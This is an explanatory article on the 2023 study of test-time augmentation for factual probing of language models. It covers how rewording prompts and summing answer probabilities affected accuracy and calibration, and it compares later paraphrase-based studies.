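# The 2023 study of test-time augmentation for factual probing by Kamoda, Heinzerling, Sakaguchi and Inui

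## How the method questions a model about a fact

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, picking up facts about the world in the process. Factual probing tests whether a model can supply a particular fact when given a prompt, a piece of text to answer or complete, that asks for it. The result often depends on the prompt's wording. One way to deal with this is test-time augmentation (TTA), which runs the model on several altered versions of the prompt and combines the answers, without retraining. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2023) tried it with up to thirty wordings per fact in *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing*. The models' confidence became a better guide to whether they were right, but the effect on accuracy was mixed.

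The study has four authors. Go Kamoda worked at Tohoku University in Japan. Benjamin Heinzerling and Keisuke Sakaguchi worked at Tohoku and at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute. Kentaro Inui worked at Tohoku, RIKEN and MBZUAI, a university for artificial intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The paper appeared in December 2023 in Findings of EMNLP, a volume attached to one of the main conferences on language processing. It does not distinguish any one author's views from the group's.

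### The problem of wording

Kamoda and colleagues illustrate the problem their method addresses with the example of a model that answers "Zurich" when asked "Where did Albert Einstein die?" Einstein died in Princeton. A tester can't tell from this one wrong answer whether the model never learned the fact, or learned it and would have answered correctly if asked "In what location did Albert Einstein pass away?"

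In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues built a test called LAMA, in which each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Dante", "born in" and "Florence". For each relation in the main sets of facts, they wrote one sentence pattern, such as "[S] was born in [O]". They then put in the subject, blanked out the object and had the model fill the gap. They defined a model as "knowing" a fact if it filled the gap correctly. The larger version of BERT, a Google model from 2018, did so for 32.3% of the facts in the largest part of the test, which covered 41 relations.

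Petroni and colleagues had already noticed that other patterns did better or worse for some relations. They concluded that their scores were a lower bound on a model's factual knowledge, and they defended using a single pattern by analogy with an ordinary database. If the database stores a relation as "works-for" and the user types "is-working-for", the query returns nothing, and nobody considers this an unfair test of the database. This defence is reasonable for comparing models, but less helpful for finding out whether a particular fact is missing from one.

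Rewording a prompt can greatly change a model's accuracy. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) changed "plays in" to "plays at" in a prompt about the positions of sports players, and accuracy on that relation rose by 23.2 percentage points. BERT completed "DirectX is developed by" with "Intel", but correctly completed "DirectX is created by" with "Microsoft".

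Neither result proves that the model held the fact all along, since a new wording might only have made a lucky guess more likely. Heinzerling and Inui had avoided this problem in an earlier experiment, described in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020, presented at a conference in 2021), by putting the facts into the model themselves. They trained RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, on 100,000 statements of the form "S was born in O" and 100,000 of the form "S died in O", until it could complete 98% of them. The statements about deaths served as a control, because a model that had only linked Einstein's name to one place could not give both Ulm for his birth and Princeton for his death.

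They then reworded the prompts for the same birthplaces, without further training. Adding an ellipsis lowered recall to 95%, and adding an exclamation mark lowered recall by eight points. The model recalled 35% of the facts with "S, who is from O", 32% with a question, and only 20% with "S is from O". Recall was between 3% and 13% for wordings that contained parentheses or also mentioned the person's death. Being from a place is not quite the same as being born there, so some of the drop may reflect a difference in meaning, but that cannot explain the drop from the exclamation mark.

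Recall tended to be worse the further a new wording was from the memorised one in the model's internal representation (correlation −0.68). A little extra training on the new wording restored recall, with 5 to 50 examples enough for the closer wordings and up to 500 needed for the most distant. The model had therefore stored the facts, but whether it recalled them depended on the prompt. The set-up probably exaggerates this problem for famous facts, because Heinzerling and Inui taught each fact in one fixed form, while ordinary text states a famous fact in many.

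Newer models have the same problem. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that rewording only the wrong options cut accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, by about 12 to 13% in models with one to eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). Frontier models, the most capable of their day, were also sensitive to phrasing.

### Why earlier prompt searches needed examples

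A question may be badly worded, so several groups before 2023 looked for better wordings. They all needed known facts for every relation they wanted to test.

Jiang and colleagues gathered candidate prompts by searching Wikipedia for phrases that connect known pairs of subject and object, and by translating existing prompts into German and back to reword them. To choose among them, they measured how often each prompt produced the right answer on a separate set of training facts, on average about 950 per relation. They could then use the best prompt alone or combine several with weights learned from the same facts. The best single prompt raised the accuracy of the smaller BERT from 31.1% to 34.1%, and a weighted combination raised it to 39.6%.

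*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) uses prompts that need not be ordinary sentences. The program starts with a row of blank slots after the subject and repeatedly swaps in the word or word fragment that most increases the probability of the right answers on the training facts, up to 1,000 per relation. For the positions of sports players, it produced "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive". Accuracy rose to 43.3%. Shin and colleagues list the need for labelled data among the method's drawbacks.

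Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, dropped words altogether. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers before processing it, and they adjusted such numbers directly, using 800 training facts per relation. This method scored 48.6%.

A prompt found by such a search works for one relation. To probe places of burial, the tester must collect the recorded burial places of hundreds of people, then do the same kind of collecting for the next relation. Kamoda and colleagues give this as their reason for seeking an alternative.

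Zhong and colleagues also found that a trained prompt can pick up answers from its training facts, which I think is the more serious problem for anyone who wants to measure knowledge. They showed that a simple word-counting classifier, with no language model, got 24.6% of the LAMA facts right after seeing only the training facts for other subjects. It had learned, for example, that anything with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA. Their own prompt search drew some correct answers from a network with random parameters, which contained no factual knowledge. One AutoPrompt prompt, for the relation "position held", made BERT answer "bishop" every time.

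 A handwritten question carries no such training, and neither does an automatic rewording of it.

### Borrowing from image recognition

TTA comes from image recognition. An engineer makes altered copies of a photograph, runs the program on each and averages the results, so that an accident of framing in one copy matters less. *A Strong Baseline for the VIPriors Data-Efficient Image Classification Challenge* (2021) gives a typical recipe with three sizes, five crops of each and a mirrored version of every crop, for a total of 30 variants of one picture. Kamoda and colleagues cite Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, who used the technique in 2012 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers have used it to measure a model's uncertainty as well as to raise accuracy, according to the survey of earlier work in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*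 (2020).

The alterations have to suit the material. *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift* (2024) rotates its pictures instead of cropping them, because each shows one organism in the middle of a dark background and cropping adds little variety. A flipped picture of a cat still shows a cat, but changing one word in a question can turn it into a different question. Kamoda and colleagues name this as the main challenge in applying TTA to text, where it had been little used.

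TTA varies the prompt, while a related technique from Xuezhi Wang and colleagues gives a model one prompt, collects several chains of reasoning and combines their results.

### From one question to thirty

Kamoda and colleagues took 12,500 facts from Wikidata, a free public database, with 500 for each of 25 relations, including place of birth, place of burial, continent, capital, official language and author. They left out facts with more than one possible object, so that each question had one right answer. According to an earlier version of the paper, they also sampled the facts to reduce the dominance of common answers. When one answer dominates a dataset, a model can score well by repeating it. In the LAMA dataset, for example, the answer to 60% of the facts about native languages is "French".

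Kamoda and colleagues wrote one question template by hand for each relation, such as "Where did {subject} die?" The method still needs a little manual work for each relation, but much less than collecting several hundred facts would.

The augmenter, the part of the method that produces new wordings, then turns each question into 29 others:

| Technique | New prompts |
|---|---|
| Synonyms chosen with GloVe | 4 |
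| Synonyms chosen with WordNet | 4 |
| Back-translation through French, Russian, German, Spanish and Japanese | 20 (4 per language) |
| Removal of stopwords | 1 |

GloVe represents words as lists of numbers, learned from which words appear near each other in text, and the augmenter treats words with similar numbers as synonyms. WordNet is a dictionary-like database that groups words by meaning. One synonym replacement changed "buried" to "inhumed". Stopwords are very common words such as "is" and "the", and removing them turns "Where is X buried?" into "Where X buried?"

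In back-translation, a translation program produces eight versions of the question in, say, French, and a second program turns each of these into eight English versions, which makes 64 candidates. Each candidate gets a score based on the probability of the whole round trip, and the augmenter keeps the four best. The translation programs were about the size of the smallest model in the study. In the one complete list of thirty prompts that Kamoda and colleagues print, three of the back-translations are identical to the original question, which therefore counts four times.

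Jiang and colleagues also used back-translation, but they had training facts with which to test the new prompts. Kamoda and colleagues had none, so they gave the model every rewording, whether good or bad.

### Ten answers to each prompt

The study covered seven models, all from before 2023:

- T5 in four sizes (Small, Large, 3B and 11B), in a version for answering questions from memory, without documents to consult
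- FLAN-T5 in two sizes (Small and XL), which had further training on tasks phrased as instructions
- T0_3B, which had training on many tasks phrased as prompts

"3B" and "11B" stand for three and eleven billion parameters. All seven models generate their answers as text, so an answer can be several words long. LAMA had allowed only answers that were a single token (one entry in the model's vocabulary), which ruled out answers like "United Kingdom".

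A model of this kind writes an answer one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Always taking the most likely one can lead to a poor answer, since a good answer may begin with a less likely token. Beam search therefore keeps several partial answers at each step. Kamoda and colleagues used a beam size of ten, so the program extends the ten most probable partial answers, keeps the ten most probable results, and repeats this until the answers are complete. Each prompt yields ten candidate answers with their probabilities, and thirty prompts yield up to 300.

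The runners-up matter. An answer that comes second under most prompts can still win once the method has combined them all.

### Adding up the probabilities

The aggregator, the part that combines the answers, gives each candidate answer y a score:

s(y) = Σᵢ P(y | pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the i-th prompt, and P(y | pᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to answer y after that prompt. The method adds these probabilities over all the prompts and chooses the answer with the largest total.

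One of the questions in the study was "What continent is Para District located on?" The largest T5 model incorrectly answered "Africa", but it gave the correct answer, South America, to several rewordings of the question. The table shows five of the prompts used in the study. The probabilities are invented to show the arithmetic, but the most likely answer in each row is the one the model actually gave.

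| Prompt | Africa | South America | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| What continent is Para District located on? (original) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| What continent is Para District based on? | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| What continent is the Para District located on? | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| What continent is Pará County on? | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| On which continent is the Para District located? | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
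| **Sum** | **1.40** | **2.30** | **0.75** |

"South America" has the highest total score, 2.30, of which 0.65 comes from the two prompts where it was the second choice. Translating the fourth prompt into Russian and back changed the place name. Para District is in Suriname, but Pará, with the accent, is a state in Brazil. The rewording may have helped because it was about a different place on the same continent.

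For their main experiments, Kamoda and colleagues decided against counting how many times each answer appears, because counts often produce ties and give the tenth answer from the beam search as much weight as the first.

Jiang and colleagues had instead combined prompts by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, which worked better in their tests than averaging the probabilities themselves. The two rules can rank answers differently. In an invented example, one answer gets probabilities of 0.90 and 0.01 under two prompts, and another gets 0.40 under both. Adding the probabilities ranks the first answer higher, by 0.91 to 0.80. Averaging the logarithms ranks the second much higher, because a very low probability under any one prompt greatly lowers an answer's score. Jiang and colleagues thought this was why their rule did better. But they had chosen their prompts by testing them. With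 untested rewordings, one garbled question could cause their rule to reject a correct answer, which is less likely when the probabilities are added.

The aggregator adds the probabilities of two answers only when their text matches exactly. It would count "Princeton" and "Princeton, New Jersey" as different answers with separate totals, so a wrong answer that the model always writes the same way could have a higher total than either.

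## When combining wordings raises or lowers accuracy

Kamoda and colleagues scored each model twice on the same 12,500 facts, once with the original question alone and once with the combined answers. An answer was correct only if it matched the one in Wikidata exactly, though they ignored capital letters for the FLAN-T5 models, which sometimes wrote "africa" for "Africa". They compared the two scores with a ratio, the relative effect:

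relative effect = (correct answers with TTA + 1) / (correct answers without TTA + 1)

A value above 1 means that TTA raised accuracy, and a value below 1 means that it lowered it. Adding 1 to both counts prevents division by zero when a model gets nothing right, and makes almost no difference with thousands of facts. A ratio can make a small gain look large when the model is weak. Going from 1% to 2% of facts correct gives a relative effect of about 2, while going from 50% to 51% gives 1.02.

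With all thirty prompts, three models improved and four got worse:

| Family | Improved | Got worse |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | Small, 3B | Large, 11B |
| FLAN-T5 | none | Small, XL |
| T0 | 3B | none |

Kamoda and colleagues show most of the changes in accuracy only as curves on a plot. The plot's scale runs from 0.90 to 1.10, so no model gained or lost much more than a tenth of its correct answers.

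### One extra prompt does harm

To see how many prompts the method needs, Kamoda and colleagues drew random sets of rewordings, added the original question to each, and averaged the results of five draws for each set size. Accuracy dropped suddenly when they added a single rewording, then recovered as they added more, levelling off at 20 to 30 prompts. Their statement that more prompts give better performance therefore holds only from two prompts upwards. Four of the seven models were still less accurate with 30 prompts than with the original question alone.

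Kamoda et al. take the drop in accuracy as a sign of how sensitive the models are to wording. The way probabilities are added may explain the drop. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 after the original question, but gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.6 after a garbled rewording. With only these two prompts, the wrong answer has the higher total. With thirty prompts, the garbled ones may produce many different wrong answers, none of which has a large total.

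Some of the levelling off comes from the study's design. A set of 25 prompts contains 24 of the 29 rewordings, so any two sets of that size share at least 19 rewordings, and only one set of 30 is possible. Results near the right-hand end of the plot could therefore hardly differ.

### Facts gained and facts lost

Many answers can change even when the relative effect is near 1. In an earlier version of the paper, Kamoda and colleagues reported how many answers changed in each direction for two of the models. The last three rows below are calculated from their figures, some of which they had rounded to whole percentages.

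| | T5-Small | T5-11B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with and without TTA | 7.1% | 28% |
| Gained: correct only with TTA | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Lost: correct only without TTA | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Wrong with and without TTA | 89% | 66% |
| **Total correct without TTA** | **8.7%** | **31.7%** |
| **Total correct with TTA** | **9.6%** | **29.9%** |
| **Relative effect** | **1.10** | **0.94** |

Combining wordings corrected about 310 of T5-Small's wrong answers and spoiled about 200 of its right ones. For T5-11B, it corrected about 240 and spoiled about 460. If each fact were an independent trial, chance would almost never produce gaps this wide. The facts are not quite independent, because each question template covers 500 of them and one bad rewording can spoil many answers at once. Even so, combining wordings probably did help T5-Small and hurt T5-11B.

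TTA has the same problem in image recognition. *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* reports that TTA can turn many correct classifications into wrong ones even when accuracy rises overall. The paper proposes learning from data how to combine the predictions, but doing this for factual probing would again require known facts.

TTA corrected about the same share of each model's wrong answers, 2.7% for T5-Small and 2.8% for T5-11B. It made 18% of T5-Small's correct answers wrong, compared with only 12% of T5-11B's. T5-11B still had the worse overall result because it had far more correct answers to lose. At these rates, gains and losses would balance for a model that got roughly 13% to 19% of the facts right without TTA.

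TTA raised accuracy for T5-Small and T5-3B but lowered it for T5-Large, which is between them in size, and for the largest T5 model. FLAN-T5-Small also got worse. These results don't fit well with Kamoda and colleagues' summary that TTA helped the "smaller models". The earlier version of the paper concluded more narrowly that only T5-Small improved significantly, with small gains for T5-3B and T0_3B.

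A low starting score would explain the contrast between T5-Small and T5-11B without model size itself being a factor, but it doesn't obviously explain the models in between. T5-Large would need a higher starting score than T5-3B, which would be surprising, and the paper doesn't print the scores needed to check this. Instruction training doesn't explain which models improved either, since T0_3B and both FLAN-T5 models had it, but T0_3B improved and the FLAN-T5 models got worse.

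### Where is Hans-Georg Gadamer buried?

Kamoda and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to poor rewordings and give one full example, a question about the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer. He taught for decades in Heidelberg, died there in 2002 and is buried in its Ziegelhausen district. The model gave the reference answer, "Heidelberg", to the original question, but the combined answer was "Erlangen, Germany".

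The thirty prompts drew 18 different answers:

| Answer | Prompts | Wordings that drew it |
|---|---|---|
| Erlangen, Germany | 7 | "Where's … buried?" (three times); the same with a full stop; "Where represents … buried?"; "Where is … inhume?"; the original with "Hans-George" for "Hans-Georg" |
| Heidelberg (correct) | 4 | "Where is … buried?" (four times) |
| Erlangen | 2 | "Where poses … buried?"; "Where is … inhumed?" |
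| in Bonn | 2 | "Accordingly is … buried?"; "Consequently is … buried?" |
| Wiesbaden, Baden-Württemberg | 2 | two versions with the name misspelled |
| 13 other answers | 1 each | |

Many of the rewordings are useless. A synonym replacement produced "Where is Hans-Georg Gadamer swallow?", to which the model answered "the throat". Translation into Japanese and back dropped Gadamer's name and produced questions about "the goodly places", and the model's answers included "Mount of Olives" and "Bethel". All four translations through Russian misspelled his name, as did two of the four through Spanish. One French version asked where he was buried "in the house", and the model answered "in the garden".

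These failures added little support for Erlangen, though, because most of the nonsense questions produced answers that no other prompt did. Much of the support for that wrong answer came from good questions. "Where's Hans-Georg Gadamer buried?" means the same as "Where is Hans-Georg Gadamer buried?", but it changed the answer from Heidelberg to Erlangen. The version with "inhumed", an unusual but correct word, also produced "Erlangen", while "Where was Hans-Georg Gadamer buried?" produced a cemetery in Munich.

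The four prompts that produced "Heidelberg" as the top answer are the original question and three back-translations identical to it. No reworded prompt, faithful or not, ranked the right answer first, so poor paraphrases can't be the whole explanation here. A perfect augmenter, one that produced only faithful rewordings and no duplicates, might have done worse on this fact because it would have removed three of the four prompts that produced "Heidelberg".

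The separate totals for "Erlangen" and "Erlangen, Germany" didn't cause the mistake either. They worked against the wrong answer, which won anyway.

The totals are sums of probabilities, but the published table gives only the top answer to each prompt, without its probability. The count of seven prompts against four therefore doesn't show whether Heidelberg lost narrowly or by a lot.

### Better rewordings and a worse way of counting

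Kamoda and colleagues tested their explanation by improving the rewordings. When they inspected the errors, they found that the relation Wikidata calls "follows" was especially hard to reword. It covers cases as different as 2 following 1, February following January, and the 2024 Paris Olympics following the 2020 Tokyo Olympics. A synonym or translation that suits the months may make no sense for the Olympics. The researchers removed all 500 facts that used this relation.

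They also generated paraphrases with GPT-3, a much larger language model from OpenAI, instead of the simple augmenter. This test covered only the four T5 models and used at most 11 prompts. With GPT-3's paraphrases, TTA raised the accuracy of every model except T5-11B, including T5-Large, whose accuracy it had lowered before. The plot's scale runs up to 1.25 this time, which suggests that the best result was clearly better than any in the main experiment.

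This is decent evidence that the quality of the rewordings matters, but weaker evidence that quality explains why some models gained accuracy and others lost it. T5-11B still got worse with good paraphrases, as one might expect of a model with many correct answers to lose, and Kamoda and colleagues did not repeat the test on the FLAN-T5 models. GPT-3 may also have helped in a way that has little to do with grammar, by using its knowledge of a vague question's subject to make the wording more specific. Some of that knowledge could then have reached the smaller model.

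The method of combining answers also affects accuracy. When Kamoda and colleagues added the answers' probabilities, TTA made T5-Small more accurate. In an appendix, they used the same rewordings but counted the answers and ignored their probabilities, a method they had rejected for their main experiments, and TTA made the T5 models less accurate.

### Paraphrases and newer models

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler revisited the method with much stronger models in *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (August 2026). They cite the 2023 study as earlier work with mixed results. All three work at Amazon Web Services, which sells access to language models and so has a financial interest in methods that use several calls per question.

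They drew 2,400 questions, 400 from each of six benchmarks. The benchmarks cover school and university subjects in English and in 14 other languages, questions about images, very hard questions written by experts, mathematics problems, and film reviews to classify as positive or negative. The main model was Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2025. It reasoned step by step before each answer, and the baseline was a single such answer.

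Kozodoi and colleagues instructed Haiku to write its own paraphrases, keeping the meaning and the correct answer the same. For comparison, they also altered the spelling at random ("What is the capital of Frnace?"), and in a third condition asked the unchanged question several times, since the model's reasoning differs from one attempt to the next. Each attempt counted as one vote. They used a separate set of questions to choose between two, four and six attempts for each method and benchmark.

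| Method | Average gain (percentage points) | 95% interval | Questions with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 1.8 | 0.88 to 2.71 | 27.4% |
| Spelling noise | 1.2 | 0.25 to 2.21 | 37.8% |
| Same question repeated | 0.9 | 0.04 to 1.79 | 22.8% |

The disagreement figures show how often the attempts at one question failed to agree. They exclude the film reviews, where the model was nearly always right. Spelling noise caused the most disagreement but raised accuracy less than paraphrases did. On the questions about images, altering the text and the picture together lowered accuracy to 65.1%, from 66.1% for a single answer. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that variety helps only if the changes preserve the meaning. This fits the complaint in the 2023 study about garbled rewordings, but the evidence is limited because the intervals for paraphrases and spelling noise overlap a great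 deal. The significant advantage that Kozodoi and colleagues report for paraphrases is over repeating the question, not over noise.

Voting worked here, although counting had failed for T5. It probably worked because each attempt contributed only its final answer and most questions had a fixed list of options, so variants of the same answer, such as "Erlangen" and "Erlangen, Germany", did not compete.

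The gains also shrank as the models got better. On the multilingual benchmark, paraphrases raised Haiku from 79.75% to 82.5%, and the larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 85.5% to 87.5%. Claude 4.5 Opus, the largest, went from 88.25% to 88.5%, a difference of one question out of 400, and spelling noise made it worse. A model that is nearly always right has little to gain from a vote and more to lose. T5-11B also lost accuracy, though it was much less accurate to begin with. Kozodoi and colleagues say that one or two points may not be worth two to six times the cost.

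None of the six benchmarks is a plain test of factual recall. Guo, Zhao and Yoshinaga provided a closer comparison in *Rephrasing to Remember* in March 2026. They tested five Qwen3 models on 200 facts from MyriadLAMA, a later relative of the LAMA test. Each model wrote up to two paraphrases of the question. The program then built a single answer by averaging the probabilities across all the wordings at every token, so different ways of writing the same place could not split the total as they did for Erlangen.

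With five worked examples in the prompt, the results were the opposite of "TTA helps smaller models". The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, fell from 27% to 12.5%, and the next smallest fell from 36.5% to 31%. The middle two hardly changed, and the largest, with 14 billion parameters, rose from 36.5% to 46%. Guo and colleagues found meaningless text and repetitions of the worked examples in what the small models had written. In the 2023 study, every model received paraphrases from the same outside programs, so a small model's poor writing could not lower its accuracy. The effect of size seems to depend a good deal on whether models write their own paraphrases.

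Guo and colleagues also report that quality was the most important property of a set of paraphrases, ahead of number and variety. By quality they mean whether the model answers correctly when given only that paraphrase. When four out of five paraphrases led to the right answer, the combined answer was right at least 91% of the time. When only one did, it was right 21 to 36% of the time. This is close to saying that combining mostly right answers gives a right answer, and it doesn't show that a paraphrase only has to be grammatical and faithful. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that a majority vote often failed to raise accuracy on factual questions, even with paraphrases they had checked for meaning.

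## Why confidence became a better guide to correctness

T5-11B got fewer facts right with TTA than without it, but its confidence became a better guide to which of its answers were right. This is useful even with a model that is usually wrong, because a user can keep the high-confidence answers and check or discard the rest.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its rate of correct answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.8 each. It is calibrated at that level if 80 answers are right, overconfident if only 50 are, and underconfident if 95 are. A calibrated model need not be accurate. One that gets 30% of all questions right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell which of its answers are right.

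### From scores to confidence

An answer's total score over thirty prompts can be far above 1, so it can't serve as a probability. Kamoda and colleagues therefore defined confidence as the chosen answer's share of all the scores:

confidence = s(chosen answer) / Σ s(y), added up over all candidate answers y

In the invented figures for Para District, "South America" had 2.30 out of a total of 4.45, a confidence of 0.52. With the original question alone, the wrong answer "Africa" would have had 0.50 out of 0.90, a confidence of 0.56.

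The total includes only the answers that the beam search returned. An answer can therefore get a high confidence even if the model gives all ten candidates a low probability, as long as that answer's probability is much higher than the others.

To test calibration, Kamoda and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence into ten bands, each 0.1 wide, and calculated the accuracy within each band. They plotted the results for the four T5 models, with and without TTA. Without TTA, high-confidence answers were right less often than their confidence implied, and this overconfidence was worst in the two largest models, T5-3B and T5-11B. With TTA, accuracy followed confidence more closely in all four models.

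In the earlier version of the paper, Kamoda and colleagues used a different test, and only on T5-11B. They ranked the model's 12,500 answers by confidence and divided them into 250 groups of 50. Starting with the most confident group and adding one group at a time, they tracked precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall (the share of all right answers accepted so far). Without TTA, precision was fairly low even among the most confident answers. TTA raised precision among those answers, and precision now rose steadily as the confidence threshold went up. A user who wanted fewer mistakes could therefore raise the threshold and accept fewer answers.

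The paper gives no figure for calibration error, so readers can judge the size of the improvement only from the curves. It doesn't plot the two FLAN-T5 models or T0_3B. It also doesn't report how many answers fell into each confidence band, so the accuracy of a band near the top might be based on only a few dozen answers.

The scale is a bigger problem. Kamoda and colleagues say only that they "normalize scores to a maximum of 1" to make the two conditions comparable, and the horizontal axis of their plot is labeled "Normalized Confidence". They may have divided every confidence by the highest one for that model and condition. If the highest confidence was 0.6, an answer with 0.3 would be plotted at 0.5. On that scale, a curve close to the ideal line doesn't show that the original confidence matched the rate of correct answers. The precision-recall test avoids this problem, since rescaling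 doesn't change which answers rank highest.

### Why disagreement lowers confidence

Averaging tends to lower confidence whether or not the chosen answer is right, so confidence can become better calibrated even as accuracy falls. (Adding the probabilities always picks the same answer as averaging them.) The table shows a made-up example with three prompts and two possible answers, where Heidelberg is correct.

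| Prompt | Heidelberg | Erlangen | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| First rewording | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Second rewording | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Average** | **0.40** | **0.60** | **0.80** |

Each prompt alone gives a confident answer, with an average confidence of 0.80. But the prompts favour different answers, and the winner of the combined vote gets only 0.60. In general, for K prompts:

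max over y of (1/K) Σᵢ P(y | pᵢ) ≤ (1/K) Σᵢ max over y of P(y | pᵢ)

The left side is the combined confidence, and the right side is the average confidence of the separate prompts. The inequality holds because, under each prompt, the combined winner is at most as probable as that prompt's top answer. The two sides are equal only when the same answer ranks first, or ties for first, under every prompt.

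The study's formula differs slightly because it divides by the total probability of the candidates. The result is a weighted average, in which a prompt counts for more if its ten candidates have a higher total probability. The same limit applies, but it concerns the average over all the prompts, so the confidence for a particular fact can still rise if the original question happened to produce an unusually unsure answer.

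In the example, TTA replaced a right answer with a wrong one but lowered the confidence from 0.80 to 0.60. Suppose this happens often enough to lower a model's accuracy from 32% to 30%, while its average confidence drops from 0.80 to 0.60. The model is then less accurate, but the gap between its confidence and its accuracy narrows from 48 percentage points to 30.

Wu and Gales derived this inequality for groups of separately trained image classifiers in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021). According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), Stephen Hora had already shown in 2004 that averaging forecasts can improve calibration when the individual forecasts are overconfident, but that an average of well-calibrated forecasts may be poorly calibrated.

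A small example shows how the second result can happen. Suppose two prompts lead a model to draw on separate clues about a question with two possible answers, and each prompt alone gives the right answer 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.8. When they give the same answer, the average confidence is still 0.8. But both are right in 64% of cases and both wrong in only 4%, so the answer they agree on is right about 94% of the time, which makes the average underconfident. Thirty rewordings of one question won't be nearly as independent, so the effect should be weaker in factual probing.

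Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, worked out how large the drop is when there are two possible answers. They used a score that is zero for a calibrated model, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. With equal weights, it works out as:

score of the average = average of the separate scores − average squared difference between their probabilities

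Confidence falls further when the members disagree more. This improves calibration if the members were overconfident to begin with, and worsens it otherwise. In one experiment, Rahaman and Thiery trained image classifiers in a way that tends to make them underconfident, then combined the predictions from repeated runs of the same network with different parts switched off. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, calibration error rose from about 5% to 9%.

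TTA was therefore likely to help the T5 models, which were overconfident, but it could make a calibrated model worse. Kamoda and colleagues report that TTA lowered confidence and also that high-confidence answers were right more often with it. Lowering every confidence by the same proportion could not explain the second result, because the same answers would stay at the top. If the rescaling worked as described above, it would also have cancelled any such uniform drop before the results were plotted.

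Averaging can change the ranking because it lowers confidence in some answers more than in others. Answers that the model gives across different wordings keep most of their confidence, while answers that depend on one wording lose it. If wrong answers depend on the wording more than right ones do, many of them drop out of the highest-confidence group. This is an empirical finding about the models rather than a mathematical guarantee, and the precision-recall result for T5-11B is the study's clearest evidence for it.

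### Twelve answers, one wording or several

Two later studies, neither of which cites the 2023 paper, support the idea that rewording helps to separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of answers gives a better measure of a model's uncertainty when the answers come from several paraphrases of a question. For each question, they collected twelve answers, either all from one wording or divided equally among two, three, four or six. This kept the number of answers constant as wordings were added, which the 2023 study had not done.

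They used 1,000 questions from each of two collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. To estimate uncertainty, they turned each answer into a list of numbers that places similar answers close together, then measured how spread out the twelve answers were. "Erlangen" and "Erlangen, Germany" could therefore count as nearly the same answer.

Cox and colleagues report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

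| AUROC on TriviaQA, twelve answers per question | 1 wording | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 83.5 | 85.0 | 86.4 | 87.4 | 86.4 |
| Llama 2 Base | 87.5 | 87.8 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 79.2 | 81.8 | 82.8 | 82.5 | 83.6 |

For GPT-3.5, AUROC rose from 83.5 with one wording to 87.4 with four. It fell at six wordings, but by about as much as it varies between repeated runs. In a smaller test with six answers per question, using six wordings once each gave an AUROC of 84.9, so they were at least as informative as twelve answers to a single wording. Accuracy did not fall. Making the model's choice of words more random also improved AUROC but lowered accuracy.

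Cox and colleagues measure what they call calibration with AUROC, which isn't calibration in the strict sense because it depends only on how answers rank by confidence. Halving every confidence would leave AUROC unchanged, but confidence would no longer match accuracy. Calibration can also improve when AUROC doesn't. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), which tested whether models can judge if one variable directly causes another, step-by-step reasoning reduced a small Gemma model's calibration error on three datasets without consistently improving its AUROC. The GPT-3.5 result is therefore closer to the precision-recall test than to the ten bands, and lower confidence alone can't explain it.

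Llama 2 Base, which was trained only to predict text, gained 0.6 points from paraphrases. Llama 2 Chat, which was trained further to be a helpful assistant, gained 4.4 points but still scored lower than the base model did with one wording. On Natural Questions, six wordings raised the base model's score by 0.1 points and the chat model's by 5.0. Cox and colleagues suggest that the further training tied the model's answers more closely to the exact wording. This is only one pair of models, but if the pattern is general, paraphrases help most with the kind of model the public uses.

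### Five templates for each relation

Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) measured calibration error directly in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*. They used 7,731 facts covering 60 relations, with five sentence templates per relation. For each fact, they filled the template with every option on a list, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran", and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the completed sentences. Because the models did not have to write an answer, the probability of an answer could not be split among different spellings.

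To calculate calibration error, Kissling and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence into 20 groups of equal size and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. An error of 0.10 means that confidence was off by ten percentage points on average. They regarded anything below that as well calibrated. Using equal groups avoids a problem that could arise in the 2023 study, where a confidence band could contain very few answers.

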